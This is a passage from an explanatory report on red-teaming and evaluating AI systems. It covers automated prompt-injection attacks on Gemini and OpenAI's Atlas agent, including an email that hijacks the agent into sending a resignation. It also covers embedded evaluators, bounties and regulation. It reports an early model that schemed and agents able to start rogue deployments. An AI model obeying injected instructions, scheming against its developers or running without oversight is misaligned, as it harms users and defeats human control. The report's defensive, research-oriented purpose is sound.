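People found the first successful attacks by hand, and the team then automated the search because models changed quickly and their answers varied at random. Against a Gemini 2.0 model without defences, at least one of three automated methods worked in more than 70% of test conversations in every scenario. Creating a highly successful attack could cost less than $10.

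Shi and colleagues next tested eight defences. In 16 of 24 combinations of attack method and defence, attacks they developed against the defended model worked at least as well as those they developed against the undefended model. In the other eight, the attacks developed against the undefended model worked better, perhaps because the defence gave the search program confusing feedback. A tester who runs only one of these two kinds of attack could therefore miss a weakness.

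Google trained Gemini 2.5 on thousands of attacks paired with responses that ignored the hidden instruction and did what the user had asked. The training included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so the team could test whether the model also resisted attacks involving a tool left out of training. The table shows how often the best attack from each method extracted a passport number from Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5.

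| Search method | Email: 2.0 → 2.5 | Calendar: 2.0 → 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Branching search through different wordings | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
| One model proposes attacks and another criticises them | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Search using random pieces of text | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

The average fell from 89% to 42%, but the branching search still nearly always succeeded with the calendar. Adding a warning not to reveal private information cut the search's success rate with the calendar from 94.6% to 6.2%. The warning could also stop the assistant from sharing private information when the user wants it to, such as sending a passport number to a travel agent.

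The tests had several gaps. The attacks needed only one harmful tool call, and most used text. Google used the same search methods to train and evaluate the model, so the results don't show how it would resist a different method. The tests also left out the public product's guardrails, which could make real attacks harder. More capable versions of Gemini weren't reliably more secure, and some were easier to attack because they followed instructions better.

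### OpenAI's trained attackers

In December 2025, OpenAI described a program that it had trained by reinforcement learning to hijack the agent in its Atlas browser. Before settling on an attack, the program can try it in a simulator, read the agent's full reasoning and actions, and revise the attack several times. Outsiders can't see that reasoning, so access to it should help OpenAI find attacks first.

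The program found attacks that led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. In OpenAI's example, a malicious email sits in a user's inbox until the user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent reads the email, follows its instructions and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

In response to a newly discovered class of attack, OpenAI trained a new version of the agent, released it to all Atlas users and strengthened the safeguards around it. The company also feeds attacks seen in real use back into the loop. It still advises users to stay logged out of sites when the agent doesn't need their accounts, to check confirmation requests carefully and to give narrow instructions. Unlike Google, it published no success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders can't judge how much the update helped.

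OpenAI has since reported results for a newer attacker, GPT-Red, which it trained against defenders that were also learning. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. It also helped cut failures against direct prompt injection to one-sixth the rate of OpenAI's best production model from four months earlier.

### Attackers that remember

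Other attackers introduced in 2026 reuse what they learn from one target on the next. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) describes a system with a library of attack strategies. The system selects the strategies most relevant to each case, records what happens and updates the library. It also keeps shorter-term notes on the current case and on earlier cases in the same set.

The memory in *ASPIRE* (2026) records why a strategy was useful and when to repeat it, because a specific attack often works only on one agent or tool. Suppose the retailer's tests show that the assistant relies too readily on delivery notices. The exact messages used in the tests may stop working when the developer replaces the model, but the attacker can still start from the general observation.

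Knowing why an attack worked also helps with repairs. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) criticises self-improving attackers that record successful strategies without stating the conditions that made them work. If the retailer knows that an address leaks only when the assistant opens an attachment after looking up an order, it can change that part of the system rather than add another general filter, as it might if it knew only that an address had leaked.

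Learning can also make an attacker repetitive. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacker in three separate runs and rewarded it only for success. By the final check, its attacks on the same goal varied 37% to 39% less in wording and meaning than they had at the start. The share of goals it achieved on the first try had risen from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. Requests framed as fiction or hypotheticals grew from 14% of successes early in training to 63% near the end.

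Longer messages may explain some of that loss, since attacks of similar length lost only 28% to 32% of their variety. Tava also looked at intermediate results before deciding when to stop, which could make the effect look more certain than it is. Still, a team that watched only the success rate would have missed the narrowing. Even a team that measured variety might have missed it at first, because variety rose early in two of the three runs.

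Designers can directly reward variety in attacks. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) had a language model write many different goals, then rewarded attacks that differed from past attempts. The attacks were considerably more varied than those from earlier general methods and remained effective.

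### People and programs compared

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), the largest direct comparison of automated and manual attacks, analysed 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges in Crucible, a red-teaming environment from the company Dreadnode. Automated approaches had a success rate of 69.5%, compared with 47.6% for manual ones. However, only 5.2% of users automated their attacks, and because they chose to do so, they may already have been more skilled than the others.

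Nasr and colleagues give two more reasons for caution with comparisons like OpenAI's 84% against 13%. Open contests attract many beginners, who lower the human average, and an attempt takes far fewer resources for a program than for a person.

Whether a program or a human tester looks more productive depends on the measure. Suppose a program makes 20,000 attempts on the retailer's assistant overnight for $40 and finds four flaws, while a tester makes 60 attempts in a day for $800 and finds two. The tester finds about 167 times as many flaws per attempt, but the program finds 40 times as many per dollar. Neither ratio is enough for the retailer to choose between them if the program could never have found the tester's two flaws.

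People and programs tend to find different attacks. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that people often miss unnatural strings of text that work very well, while programs don't naturally arrive at some strategies that people have discovered, such as spreading an attack over several turns of conversation. By 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues had trained an automated attacker to do this, so automation can catch up once researchers know what to build into it.

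A program has more difficulty finding a kind of harm that nobody has defined. If every goal concerns refunds and addresses, an automated attacker won't report that the assistant humiliates bereaved customers. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes an attacker that accepts new goals in ordinary language, which reduces this problem. But a person still has to think of the goal, and according to the paper, deciding whether an answer is harmful can require specialist knowledge. The researchers also didn't specifically train or test the attacker in languages other than English.

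Companies still pay people to devise attacks on AI systems. Gray Swan relaunched its red-teaming contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

### When the judge is wrong

Automated judges produce both false positives and false negatives. Three papers that checked automated judges against human labels found very different patterns of error. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) tested how tense and language affect models' safety, *SARSteer* (2025) tested a defence for models that process audio, and *SynChain* (2026) tested attacks on agents that operate computers.

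| Audit | Cases checked | Harmful cases missed | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 270 responses | 26 | 10 |
| *SARSteer* | 500 responses | 3 | 43 |
| *SynChain* | 100 records of agents' actions | 0 | 4 |

The paper reports a false negative rate of 9.6% in the first audit, which is 26 of all 270 responses. The other figures imply that about 194 responses were harmful, so the judge missed roughly 13% of the harmful ones. In the second audit, the judge wrongly flagged 43 of 314 harmless responses, or 14%. All 43 began with a clear refusal and then discussed the topic harmlessly.

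A judge with that error rate would be hard to use on a system that rarely fails. If 3 of the retailer's 300 nightly attacks succeeded, and the judge flagged all 3 along with 14% of the other 297, staff would receive about 45 alarms, and about 42 of them (93%) would be false. The same judge would look accurate in a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results, based on 6,642 human labels of answers that four models gave to five kinds of attack. On a balanced sample, four widely used judges did little better than chance. Combining their votes didn't solve the problem, because the judges were sometimes wrong even when nearly all of them agreed.

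The test was deliberately hard because people labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged, which excluded the many plain refusals that are easy to classify. According to the paper's counts, 1,437 of the flagged answers were harmful and 5,205 were harmless. The paper's percentages are reversed, but its description of the ratings supports the counts. If the counts are right, more than three quarters of the answers flagged by that other judge were harmless.

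The error can change which attack seems strongest. In one comparison, the method with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. It generated a huge number of attempts, which gave it more chances to produce an answer that the judge wrongly counted as a success. An attacker that learns from a judge may likewise improve by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of the system's weaknesses.

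The researchers recommend multiplying the success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged answers that are real successes. They also recommend collecting several flagged answers for each goal. If precision is 22%, one flagged answer has a 22% chance of being a real success, while ten have a 92% chance of including at least one. The 92% figure assumes that the judge's errors are independent, but a judge that wrongly flags one polite refusal may also flag similar ones.

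Where possible, it is better to judge what an agent did than what it said. *SynChain*'s judge agreed with people in 96 of 100 cases because it could look for evidence of the agent's actions. The retailer's test system can likewise check whether the order database released a stranger's record or the payment software issued a refund. It would still need a language model or a person to decide whether a reply was insulting.

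### Defences fitted to the house attacker

A developer that trains its system against its own attacker may teach the system to stop only that attacker. Google first tested Gemini 2.5 with 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, and the attacks' success rate fell from 92% to 18%. New attacks developed against Gemini 2.5 then reached a 94.6% success rate in the calendar scenario. The two tests covered different ranges of tools, but Shi and colleagues concluded that stopping after the first would have made the model look more robust than it was.

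Bullwinkel and colleagues found a similar weakness. After training against their strongest attacker, the defender's failure rate on one standard set of harmful requests fell from 18.8% to 4.7%. On a set of jailbreaks that differed in style from the training attacks, it fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. They think the attacker's narrow range of strategies may explain the difference. Two recent techniques for preserving variety in a model's word choices did not make those strategies more diverse.

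Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large set of discovered attacks may be one attack repeated.

The same concern applies to OpenAI's figure, reported by IT Brief UK, that GPT-5.6 Sol resists 99.95% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, so the figure is evidence that the training worked, but weaker evidence that the model would resist an unfamiliar attacker. UK AISI's testers jailbroke the model before its launch, although they used a different kind of attack.

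Fitting defences to known attacks is still useful, because criminals reuse them too. Developers can reduce the risk of overconfidence by keeping at least one attack method out of training and testing with it. Bullwinkel and colleagues also suggest rewarding new strategies, training against several defenders and adding jailbreaks from outside sources. A defence outside the model, such as the order database's limit on whose records it releases, can help against attacks that nobody has tried.

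### A growing list of old failures

Regression tests have a related problem, since a team usually adds an attack to the list when it intends to fix the flaw. Suppose the retailer has 400 stored attacks and its assistant stops 396, or 99%. The team then adds 600 close variants of an attack the assistant already stops, and it stops them all. The pass rate rises to 99.6%, but the assistant is no safer.

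Automation makes this more likely because it can produce variants with little effort. By the end of Tava's three runs, between 13% and 21% of the attacks on the same goal were near-duplicates of one another, even by a strict definition. Grouping attacks by the underlying flaw would give a more informative count. If the retailer's 1,000 stored attacks exploit only 35 flaws, the retailer should report how many of those flaws have returned.

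The list is still worth running every night to catch old flaws that an update has reopened, as long as the retailer reports the success rate of newly developed attacks separately. If the regression tests keep passing while new attacks succeed more often, the old fixes are holding but the assistant as a whole is getting easier to attack.

### What can run every day

Every day, programs can rerun stored attacks, produce variants, compare system versions after an update and group similar failures. They can also search for new attacks when success is a specific action that can be confirmed in a log. The retailer could safely leave them running overnight on a test copy, searching for attacks that leak records or trigger unauthorised refunds, and staff could read the confirmed cases in the morning.

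People still need to decide what counts as harm, invent goals nobody has listed, and judge answers that depend on expertise, culture or tone. They also have to decide whether to fix a flaw with new training, a filter or a restriction on what the system can do. An automated attacker can suggest options, but people can't tell from its score which customers a failure would hurt most.

Someone must also check the judge's work, including the answers it marked as safe. If staff read only the answers it flagged, they will find false alarms but never the harmful answers it missed. If 2% of the answers marked safe are harmful, reading 50 of them at random gives a 64% chance of finding at least one, and reading 150 gives a 95% chance. The retailer could spread those 150 over a week, at about 21 a day.

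## How AI developers and outside testers run it

After staff confirm that an attack works, someone has to decide how serious the flaw is, fix it and check the fix. Developers seldom publish the full history of a single flaw, so the example here is invented.

### From a finding to a fix

Suppose a tester hides an instruction in a calendar invitation and sends it to someone who uses a developer's email agent. When the recipient asks the agent about the day's meetings, it reads the invitation and forwards a password-reset code to the tester. She repeats the attack 20 times, and it works eight times.

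| Stage | What happens to the calendar flaw | Why it might stall |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The tester saves the invitation, the full conversation and the model version | Nobody else can reproduce the attack, because the agent's answers vary |
| Severity rating | Staff rate it high, since it takes little skill and opens up people's accounts | The rating scale covers break-ins but not other harms |
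| Assignment | A manager gives it to the team that runs the email tool | The model, tool and filter teams each think it belongs to another team |
| Fix | The tool now asks the user before it forwards a code | A full remedy needs new training, which has to wait for the next model |
| Regression test | The team reruns the invitation after every update | The tests run on the model alone, without the email tool |
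| Retest | The tester writes new invitations for the repaired agent | Her contract has ended |
| Disclosure | The developer tells users and publishes the flaw | The details could help attackers or competitors |

A fix can be quick, as when OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent in one day. Fixes are harder to check when outsiders can't test the final version, as happened with GPT-5.5.

Rerunning the stored invitation 20 times would expose a fix that did nothing, but it could miss that a fix was only partial. If a fix cut the invitation's success rate from 40% to 5%, the invitation would still fail all 20 times in 36% of such tests, and the team could close the case even though the invitation sometimes worked.

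Majumdar and colleagues want people to be able to report blind spots and bad assumptions without blame, but they don't expect an organisation to fix every risk its red team finds. A developer can reasonably accept a minor flaw, provided that a named person makes the decision and sets a date to review it, because otherwise nobody can later tell whether the risk was accepted or forgotten.

### Microsoft's schedule for deployed agents

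Google continuously tests Gemini with automated attacks, and OpenAI does much the same with its browser agent. Few companies that deploy agents could do this. Microsoft's *Establish Recurring AI Red Teaming Validation Cadence* offers them a less demanding schedule and, unlike NIST, gives specific intervals. It suggests starting with a scan every quarter for high-risk agents and every six months for lower-risk ones, and scanning again after a significant change such as a model upgrade or a new tool.

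Microsoft doesn't explain why it chose a quarterly schedule. By the exposure formula given earlier, if each scan has a 50% chance of finding a flaw, finding it would take about four and a half months on average with quarterly scans and about nine months with half-yearly scans. Triggered scans therefore matter more than scheduled ones for an agent that changes often. Microsoft's description of the schedule as "continuous adversarial pressure" overstates how often an agent is tested when it is scanned twice a year.

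Each scan should include the attacks from the original test and any that the security team has added since. Staff then compare the results with earlier ones to see whether security is improving. Adding new attacks can lower the overall score even if the agent does no worse on the old ones. Suppose an agent withstands 190 of 200 attacks in March. In June it withstands 190 of the same 200, and 30 of 50 new ones. Its overall score falls from 95% to 88%.

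Microsoft treats it as a security regression when an agent passes every test at deployment and then fails new scenarios after a model update. The failures show a regression only if the old version would have withstood the new attacks. The team can check by running those attacks on the old version too, if the model's developer still offers it.

The guidance also promotes a Microsoft product, Foundry Control Plane, which schedules the scans and collects results from all of a company's agents. Central scheduling helps because individual teams may forget to run scans. But the scans are automated, so a company that followed the schedule exactly might never ask a person to attack its agents.

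### Bug bounties

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders for each valid flaw they report, usually with no end date. This is the cheapest way to keep human attackers interested in a system, because the company pays only for results. The flaws they find depend on which kinds the company pays for.

OpenAI opened its bounty in April 2023, offering between $200 and $20,000 for security flaws and excluding jailbreaks. In March 2025 it raised the maximum to $100,000 for exceptional findings. Google started a separate bounty for its AI products in October 2025, with rewards of up to $30,000, and reported that it had paid more than $430,000 for AI-related flaws over the previous two years. Google also excluded jailbreaks and asked people to report bad content through the products themselves. The tester in the calendar example could probably have claimed a reward from either company for the stolen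 code, but someone who talked a chatbot into giving dangerous advice could not.

Separate bounties cover some of those cases. In May 2025 Anthropic offered invited testers up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of its classifiers, and that summer OpenAI offered the same amount for one that defeated ChatGPT Agent's biological safeguards. The counts of high-risk flaws in the discussion of repeated attempts came from Anthropic's earlier programmes and are still among the few detailed results published from any AI bounty.

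Bounties become harder to interpret as defences improve. If one in 50 people who each spend 40 hours on a system wins $25,000, the average pay is $12.50 an hour. Skilled testers can earn far more elsewhere, so a year with few successful attacks may mean the system is strong or the best testers have stopped trying. A company could make the results easier to interpret by publishing how many people took part and for how long, as Anthropic did for its classifier tests.

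### What system cards disclose

Developers report most of their red-teaming in system cards, documents they publish with a new model. The cards give more detail about who tested a model than about how long each test took or what happened afterwards.

In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI reported more than 9,000 hours of work by over 400 outside testers and experts. That averages about 22 hours each, less than the average of 27 hours that successful testers needed to find a universal jailbreak in one of Anthropic's systems. A few people may have worked for weeks, so the total alone doesn't show whether anyone had time for a difficult attack.

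Another problem is that outsiders often test a version that customers never use. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors of its o3 model had received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of deception and sabotage in GPT-5.6 that compared the model with checkpoints from before its release. Such comparisons can show when a problem appeared.

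Testing early also gives developers time to act on the results. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, reports that Apollo Research, a group that studies whether models deceive their developers, advised against releasing an early version because of how often it schemed. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version, so Apollo's warning was about a version that never went on sale.

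Google has sometimes released a model before publishing the documentation for it. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available as an experimental release in March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later. Customers who started using the model immediately had to choose it without seeing the card.

A card published at release can't cover what testers find later. Some newer reports follow a company instead of a model. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of release dates, and tentatively planned another for late 2026. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could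 not make them highly robust.

### Assessors who work inside the companies

METR has also sent people into AI companies to attack their internal defences. METR's *Updates* lists two such exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic in March and one at OpenAI in October. Someone from another research group, Redwood Research, took part in the OpenAI exercise. Both exercises were time-limited, with testers given inside access for three weeks to test systems that monitor the company's own AI agents for misbehaviour. The testers found several new vulnerabilities each time.

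The case for letting outside testers stay longer grew stronger after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from models that a company uses internally long before release. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every agent, and an outsider with access only to the model can't see those procedures.

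In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access. The arrangements that followed differ considerably.

#### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment, desks and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within categories agreed in advance, but it decides whether a passage belongs in one of them.

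The first results came out three weeks later in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. METR could say that redactions had been made and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

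METR could also disagree with Anthropic, its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

A report isn't necessarily fuller when the developer can't veto it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic block publication or remove any passage, but Anthropic removed nothing. This is probably because the reviewers saw only the company's internal report, whereas the embedded team saw far more that was worth hiding. Deeper access may therefore widen the gap between what assessors know and what they can publish.

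#### Four groups at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of these agreements from the assessors' side. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the other two in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

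| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected checkpoints, training data and monitoring records |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model while OpenAI trains it | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of what it learns |
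| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Sets its own priorities within that run, with access to its checkpoints and records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and their raw reasoning |

Goodfire's role looks much like contract work to Mowshowitz. Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers computing costs and must approve the people Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access during the work, and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

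OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. According to Apollo Research's terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

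Transluce's staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but Transluce has agreed not to publish results about such models. If Apollo Research is right that some of the worst risks arise during internal use, the public will learn least about what may be the most serious risks. The unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access.

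These terms disappointed people who had expected the access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale objects that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

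### Depth and independence

Long access helps testers see more because they can trace a problem back to the training data, ask the engineer who built a monitor what it doesn't check, and return after a fix. Von Arx also values interviews because employees can point out what an assessor has missed.

The objection is that the same closeness makes assessors dependent on the company. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, close social ties to Anthropic's staff, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed some of those ties itself, including a research centre that it shares with staff from AI companies. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR as an auditor.

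Anthropic's comparison of METR to resident bank examiners is weak in one respect. Bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers over the bank, and the bank can't end the arrangement, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

METR's account of its four-company exercise is better evidence than the social ties, because it describes how dependence on the companies affected the work. METR let each company withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so readers can't tell which of the four was most careless. METR stands by its conclusions, and its choices are understandable because it needs companies to invite it back.

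Money is less of a problem for METR, which is funded by donations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. Donors committed about $71 million over six months in 2026. METR has also criticised a company that invited it. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and found that part of the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. It later published both the original review and an updated one written in anticipation of Anthropic's corrections.

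Assessors can also check redactions if they are allowed to read the redacted text. In an earlier review, METR (2026) examined five redacted passages in an Anthropic report and judged that none would have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk. Four were labelled "intellectual property", but METR noted that one of these contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. Readers have to rely on METR's judgment because they cannot see the redacted text themselves.

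Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the deeper difficulty is that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. An auditor can certify a company's accounts because accountants agree on the rules. Without such rules, an AI assessor's verdict is a judgement, and other experts need to see the evidence to challenge it. EconoTimes reported a related point from Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, who told a conference that inconsistent methods make evaluators' results hard to compare.

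On balance, the access seems worth having. In three weeks inside each company, METR found vulnerabilities that the company's own staff had apparently missed and that an outsider without that access couldn't have looked for. Evaluators do lose some independence, but this affects what they publish more than what they find. They would lose less if someone other than the company decided who stays and what counts as confidential. Anthropic set a target of 15 December 2026 for proposing how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

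### What EU law requires

Most of these practices are voluntary, but the European Union sets a legal minimum for the largest developers. Article 55 of its AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and a model is presumed to be in this category if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Providers must evaluate these models with up-to-date methods, including conducting and documenting adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. The duty took effect in August 2025, and the Act allowed the European Commission to fine providers from August 2026.

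The article doesn't set a testing frequency or require outside testers. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the Commission published in July 2025, is more specific. The code is voluntary, but following it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused.

Signatories carry out a full assessment of systemic risk before they put a model on the market. Between full assessments, they run lighter evaluations, which can be automated, at trigger points they define. A trigger can be a date, a stage of development, an increase in computing power or a new ability such as access to tools. They also monitor the model after release and give independent evaluators free access to help with the monitoring.

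A signatory must repeat the full assessment if something seriously undermines its reasons for considering the model safe enough. The code's examples include further training, new tools and serious incidents. If the change is deliberate, the signatory must finish the new assessment before customers receive the changed model. For its most capable models, it must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or another exception applies.

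Outside evaluators must also take part in the full assessment, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. "Similar" is open to interpretation, and a company in a hurry has a reason to interpret it broadly.

The code comes closer to a continuous programme than NIST's guidance does, because it combines triggers with a six-month limit on how old a report can be. But the limit applies to the report, so a developer could meet it by adding a few automated tests and no new human attacks. The duties also cover only systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. Giving away refunds or strangers' addresses would rarely count as a systemic risk, so a business that rents a model can't assume that European law has made the developer test for those failures.

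## A worked programme for an organisation that uses AI

A business that rents its model has to plan and pay for most of its own tests. A bank is a harder case than the retailer, because its assistant can move customers' money and government examiners may ask how the bank tests it. The bank and its figures are invented for illustration.

The organisation has 400,000 customers, who start about 2,000 chats a day with an assistant that runs on a supplier's model. The assistant searches internal documents, such as fee tables and staff procedures. It can also read the logged-in customer's balance and transactions, block a card, refund a fee of up to $50, and pay up to $500 a day to someone the customer has paid before.

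### Risks and tolerances

Staff begin with MAP. Under MAP 1.1 they write down what the assistant is for and who will use it, including people who help an elderly parent with an account and thieves who have stolen a login. They also list everyone who can write text that the assistant reads. Under MAP 5.1 they estimate how likely and how serious each harm is, and under MAP 1.5 they set a tolerance for it. They end up with 24 risks, including these five:

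| Risk | What the bank will tolerate |
|---|---|
| The assistant makes a payment the customer didn't ask for | No success in 600 test attacks, plus a $500 daily limit in the payment software |
| It reveals another customer's data | No success in 600 test attacks, plus account software that releases only the logged-in customer's records |
| It refunds fees that the customer owes | Up to $2,000 a month |
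| It gives the wrong deadline for disputing a card payment | One wrong answer in 500 |
| It fails to block a stolen card | One failure in 1,000 requests, with a phone line as backup |

The bank doesn't set its tolerance for unauthorised payments at zero, because no test could confirm it. If 600 attacks all fail, the 3/*n* rule only puts the success rate of similar attacks below about 0.5%. The daily limit caps what a thief can take from one customer if an attack succeeds. Even for wrong deadlines, showing that the error rate is below the tolerance of one in 500 takes about 1,500 correct answers in a row.

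In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published a framework for its examiners that also ranks uses of AI by their consequences. The OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft text. By that reasoning, the assistant's payment tool deserves more testing than its answers about mortgage rates, although the tool is much simpler software.

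### The testing schedule

The budget is based on assumed rates of $100 an hour for staff and $250 an hour for outside specialists. It covers a year with one major release, so the bank pays for two outside campaigns.

| Layer | Owner | Hours a year | Cost a year | Main AI RMF subcategory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated regression tests every night | Assistant team | 200 | $35,000 | MEASURE 1.2 |
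| Tests at each change | Assistant team | 240 | $30,000 | MANAGE 3.2 and 4.1 |
| Human round every quarter | Validation team | 400 | $40,000 | MEASURE 2.7 and 3.1 |
| Outside campaign every year and before a major release | Chief risk officer | 480 | $120,000 | MEASURE 1.3 |
| Reading real chats and complaints | Customer service manager | 150 | $15,000 | MEASURE 2.4 and 3.3 |
| Confirming, fixing and retesting flaws | Owner of the faulty part | 600 | $60,000 | MANAGE 4.2 |
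| **Total** | | **2,070** | **$300,000** | |

The first two rows include $21,000 for computing. Every night, software attacks a copy of the assistant connected to 500 invented customers. It sends one stored attack for each of 60 known flaws and repeats the full set until each attack has been sent five times. It then sends 100 new attacks from a generator. Staff read the confirmed failures in the morning.

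The bank expects to make about 20 minor changes a year, each needing six hours of testing, and four major ones, each needing 30 hours. In the quarterly round, five employees from the fraud, complaints and branch teams attack the assistant for two days. They spend the first day on risks from the MAP list and the second on whatever they like, since the list may be incomplete. For an outside campaign, the bank brings in three specialists for two weeks.

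The owners differ so that nobody checks only their own work. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an insurer, recommends a similar division of work in its response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Under its proposal, the owner of a deployment demonstrates its controls and tests, and a separate function challenges the test plan and thresholds. Internal audit then assesses whether the controls work, and outsiders step in where the institution lacks independence or expertise. In this example, internal audit has its own budget and checks once a year that the tests in the table took place.

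Outside campaigns may be worth protecting from cuts, even though they take 40% of the money and provide less than a quarter of the hours. The public contests suggest that a few unusually skilled people find many of the attacks that work widely, and the bank may employ none of them.

The last row is even easier to forget. If it takes 15 hours to confirm, fix and retest a flaw, 600 hours are enough for 40 flaws. If the testers find 60, the other 20 must wait until there is more money. The bank should therefore fund repairs before funding more test attacks.

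### Testing a model that belongs to a supplier

The bank can attack the supplier's model only from outside. When an attack fails, the bank can't tell whether the model refused or a filter at the supplier caught the message, so it doesn't know which change would remove the protection. The bank also can't retrain the model. If the model obeys instructions hidden in documents, the bank can report the flaw and restrict what the assistant reads or does, but it has to wait for the supplier to fix the model.

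The bank needs its supplier's permission to run the attacks, because the supplier's terms may forbid them and its abuse detection may suspend the account that sends them. Before signing, the bank negotiates four clauses: permission to test, 30 days' notice of a new model version, the right to stay on the old version during that time, and prompt notice of security incidents. A large bank may get all four, but a small one may have to accept the standard contract.

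Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary of the examiners' framework, notes that banks may adapt the scope and frequency of their risk management to how much they rely on third-party or continuously updated models. This bank has a reason to test more often, because it can't control when the model changes.

To detect unannounced changes, the nightly software also sends the assistant 200 ordinary questions and counts how many it hands over to staff. The count is usually 10, and if it reaches 20, the bank assumes that something has changed. Chance alone would produce a count that high about once a year, if the answers vary independently. A change that doubled the handover rate would produce one on slightly more than half of nights, and would have about a 90% chance of doing so within three nights. The check would miss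 a change that weakened the model's refusals but left its ordinary answers alone, though the stored attacks might catch it.

The bank's full list of triggers is as follows:

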